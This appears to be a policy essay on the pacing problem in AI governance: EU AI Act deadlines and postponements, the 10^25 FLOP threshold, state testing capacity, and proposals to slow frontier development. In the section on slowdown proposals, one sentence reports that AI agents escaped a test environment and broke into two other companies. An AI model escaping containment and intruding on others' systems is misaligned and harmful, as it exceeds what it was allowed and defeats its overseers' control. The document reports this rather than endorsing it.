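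The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology "changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Gary Marchant found that many laws assume technology stands still, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello.

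David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. One of his examples is a British Royal Commission of the early 20th century, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem, but it could worsen Collingridge's dilemma by acting on even less evidence. Collingridge advised making decisions whose errors can be found early and corrected easily. An AI rule can meet this standard even if its first version is partly wrong.

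### How the EU AI Act fell behind its own timetable

The EU AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI with one law. The dates below come mainly from European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
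| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, an amendment, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and the Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification apps applies |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses apply |
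| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply |

The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. This works for a program with a single use, such as ranking job applications, but a language model can also write software and give medical advice. During the negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament therefore added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities.

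The high-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, so the duties would cover many of the systems a benefits office might buy. The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them six days before that date. It gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the main reasons. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the matching duty. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

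The high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. During the 16-month postponement, time horizons would grow about fivefold if they double every seven months and 13-fold if they double every 4.3 months. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only gained time. That is a fair criticism of the postponement, since a later date doesn't produce any standards. But it understates the rest of the Omnibus, which added two bans and gave the Commission's AI Office more power to investigate companies.

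The Omnibus also gives suppliers a reason not to update. A supplier that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. If replacing the language model counts as such a change, an office could be left with an old, less accurate model because its supplier wants to avoid the duties.

The nudification ban took effect much faster. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the Omnibus likewise bans AI-made child sexual abuse material. The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained neither ban, yet both applied about a year later. The EU can evidently legislate quickly against a narrow, visible harm, but it acted only after the apps had spread, as Collingridge would have expected.

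### Why a threshold of 10^25 operations ages

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, in the text published by the European Commission, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

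A regulator can estimate a model's training compute in two ways before anyone has tested the model. One method counts the operations the chips perform. If a company trains on 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip averages 40% of its maximum 10^15 operations a second, the total is about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. The other method multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of training tokens and by six. With 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10^25. If a company's two figures differ widely, the regulator has a reason to investigate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, recommends asking for both.

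The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models at a given time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Most of those models will be far from the frontier.

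Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's experiments with small models, then after about 14 months a developer could match GPT-4 without crossing the threshold. The threshold therefore becomes too low to single out frontier models and too high to catch every model with a given ability. The next table assumes that the largest training runs also grow fivefold a year.

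| Purpose of the threshold | Where it should be after three years |
|---|---|
| Cover the same share of the frontier | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Cover every model with the original level of ability | 1.5 × 10^24 |

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 850, so nobody can sensibly update the threshold without first deciding what it is for. Erben and colleagues want it to track the frontier. They recommend raising it to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only about 17 months of growth. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

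They also suggest setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth. The largest in Epoch AI's 2025 list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, six would have been above a tenth of that, and only two above 10^26. This rule needs no new decision each year, but it depends on companies reporting their largest runs honestly. It would also exempt a model that became dangerous through reinforcement learning with a modest amount of compute, though the Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk case by case.

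### Who has to measure what

The table compares five ways to keep a rule current.

| Tool | Who measures what |
|---|---|
| Outcome-based duty | The company shows that its safeguards prevent a harm, and the regulator tests them |
| Power to update by regulation | The regulator checks whether a number in the law still covers the right systems |
| Expiry date | Reviewers evaluate the rule before the legislature votes on renewing it |
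| Sandbox | A company and the regulator record errors and benefits in a supervised trial |
| Capability trigger | The company or a state body tests whether a model has reached a stated ability |

The nudification ban is partly an outcome-based duty. It covers apps made for nudification, but also any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards have to match the state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as filters improve, without a new law. But a company can't be sure in advance that it complies, and the regulator needs enough skilled staff to prove that it doesn't. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 gets through takes about 3,000 attempts, all of which must fail, and the whole test may have to be repeated for a new model.

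Legislators can also weaken such duties. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Omnibus requires them only to take measures to support that understanding, because the European Parliament and Council considered the stricter duty unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome for small firms. An agency could now comply by running a course, even if its staff learned nothing from it.

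The AI Act's computing threshold shows how a power to update rules can fail. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on a change, and that France and Germany wanted a higher number to help their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists the threshold review among the Commission's priorities in February. But by April the Commission had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A legislature could prevent this kind of delay by writing a default formula into the law that applies unless the regulator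 publishes a reason to depart from it.

An expiry date forces a decision, but not necessarily a careful one. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions of the US Patriot Act that were about to expire. A useful programme can also lapse because the legislature is busy, as the US Technology Modernization Fund did for two months. A rule that expires after five years has to last through more than eight doublings, even at the slow rate of one every seven months. A two-year term with an independent evaluation six months before the end would suit AI better, provided the rule continues briefly if the vote is late.

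In a sandbox, a company tries out a system under conditions agreed with the regulator, as in Utah's prescription pilots. This lets the regulator learn about a technology before it writes general rules. EU countries must each have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original Act required. The high-risk duties apply four months after that deadline, which leaves little time to use the results. Companies that volunteer are also likely to be better prepared than the rest, and an agency that has publicly backed a trial may be reluctant to report that it failed.

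### Triggers and how early to set them

The Commission originally wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the standards, with the duties applying six or 12 months after it confirmed that companies had the means to comply. The Council and Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around. Tying the start date to the standards also gives anyone who wants to avoid the duties a reason to delay the standards, which companies help to write.

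A capability trigger instead imposes a duty once a model can do something specific. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act already uses risk tiers. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal for providers to estimate when future models will pass the highest tier reached so far. These estimates would give regulators time to prepare, but forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong by a factor of four or five within a year.

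If a duty takes time to put into practice, the trigger has to come before the danger:

trigger level = danger level · 2^(−L/D)

Suppose a government wants new security rules in place before AI agents can complete cyberattacks that would take an expert 40 hours, and it needs nine months to apply them. If the length of the attacks agents can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the government should start applying the rules when agents can complete attacks of about 11 hours. With a doubling time of three months, it should start at five hours, and with a doubling time of eight months, at 18. A cautious government would choose five hours and accept that the rules may take effect earlier than necessary.

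Measuring that ability is harder than writing it into law. The UK AI Security Institute's longest cyber task took an expert 12 hours, so the institute could hardly have applied an 11-hour trigger with confidence. The result also depends on the token budget and the software around the model, so the law should fix both or require testers to report the best result they can get. One large model can also jump past the trigger between two tests. If the duty to test begins only at release, nobody outside the company will notice a model it uses internally for months.

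### State bodies that test models

A government that relies on triggers needs staff who can run the tests. Britain's institute built its expertise mostly through voluntary agreements with developers, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has worked similarly. The EU has gone further by giving its testers legal powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

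The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when those powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With the same staff, there would be three to eight models above the present threshold for each employee by the end of 2028. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, so 36 people doing nothing else could complete fewer than 60 assessments of that size a year. This is a practical argument for a higher threshold, because a regulator that has to look at 300 models will examine few of them well.

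Testing bodies also depend on the companies for access. Anthropic was able to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A state body with a legal right to see such evidence could at least use it confidentially, but it can lose its independence in other ways, for instance if its staff expect to work for the companies later.

Governments that can't afford their own testers can use the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises research and makes no policy recommendations. In 2025, the report added interim updates on capabilities in October and on safeguards in November, because yearly publication had proved too slow. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, time horizons grow about sevenfold between yearly editions. Officials can rely on an edition to explain how a risk arises, but they should use recent tests to judge current capabilities.

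### Proposals to slow the frontier

Institutions could also catch up if AI developed more slowly. Support for a slowdown grew after OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

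A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to make a slowdown possible but were not asking for an immediate one. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further in a letter calling on the companies to agree immediately on a common pace (New York State Assembly, 2026).

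Companies find this hard to do alone because each falls behind if it slows down while the others don't. The table shows invented payoffs for two companies, with company A's listed first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each company gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Suppose they agree to slow down, and a company caught racing loses three points. Slowing down is then the better choice for both if the chance of being caught is above one in three. The employees asked for technical tools because a promise to slow down is worth little without a way to detect cheating.

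*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is one of the two most detailed American proposals. Its main new idea is that a company should wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

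A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Sanders's office announced on 3 September, would permanently ban superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A court could decide that some current models already meet this definition. The pause would also give anyone who wants it to last a reason to obstruct the new regulator.

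### Would a wait give institutions enough time?

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested Amodei's proposed waiting period in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but even if each day of waiting kept producing about 2.1 days of delay, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months.

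The result comes from one model, and the AI Futures Project has had to revise its forecasts substantially. It also measures only the delay, not the chance that evaluators could use the 60 days to find a fault before the new AI model had written any of its successor's code. The gain for public institutions would still be modest. Moving the whole trend back by 126 days would give them about one doubling time at METR's January rate, and the EU has postponed its own high-risk duties by almost four times as long.

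### Regulatory capture and foreign competition

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is shaping the rules for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks's worry is reasonable, because testing costs weigh more on small companies. A $5 million evaluation adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50% to that of a $10 million one.

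A threshold that exempts small training runs would remove most of that problem. The wait would hurt the leading companies most, since they have the strongest models to hold back, and several supporters of stricter rules have no stake in Anthropic. Legislators can therefore judge Amodei's plan by its contents. They should be suspicious if companies choose their own evaluators, or if a weak federal law overrides stronger state ones. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the plan as a federal minimum that states could exceed, so it would not override stronger state laws.

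Rules made in one country also leave foreign competitors free to continue. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. A 126-day delay would use up the whole lead at the low end of that range and more than half of it at the high end. An American delay of that length would therefore be a real concession unless China accepted a similar one.

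Supporters reply that this is the reason to work with other countries. The Sanders and Casar bill calls for international agreements, while the employees' statement asks only for an international effort to develop the tools. Under an agreement, countries would need to verify each other's training runs, and many of the tools for doing so don't exist yet. Building them would not slow anyone down, so a government can begin even if it rejects a slowdown today. The EU can also set conditions for access to its market, wherever a model was built. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei requested in September has been European law since August 2025. The US government would still need to decide on the antitrust waiver he requested so that American companies could coordinate on safety.
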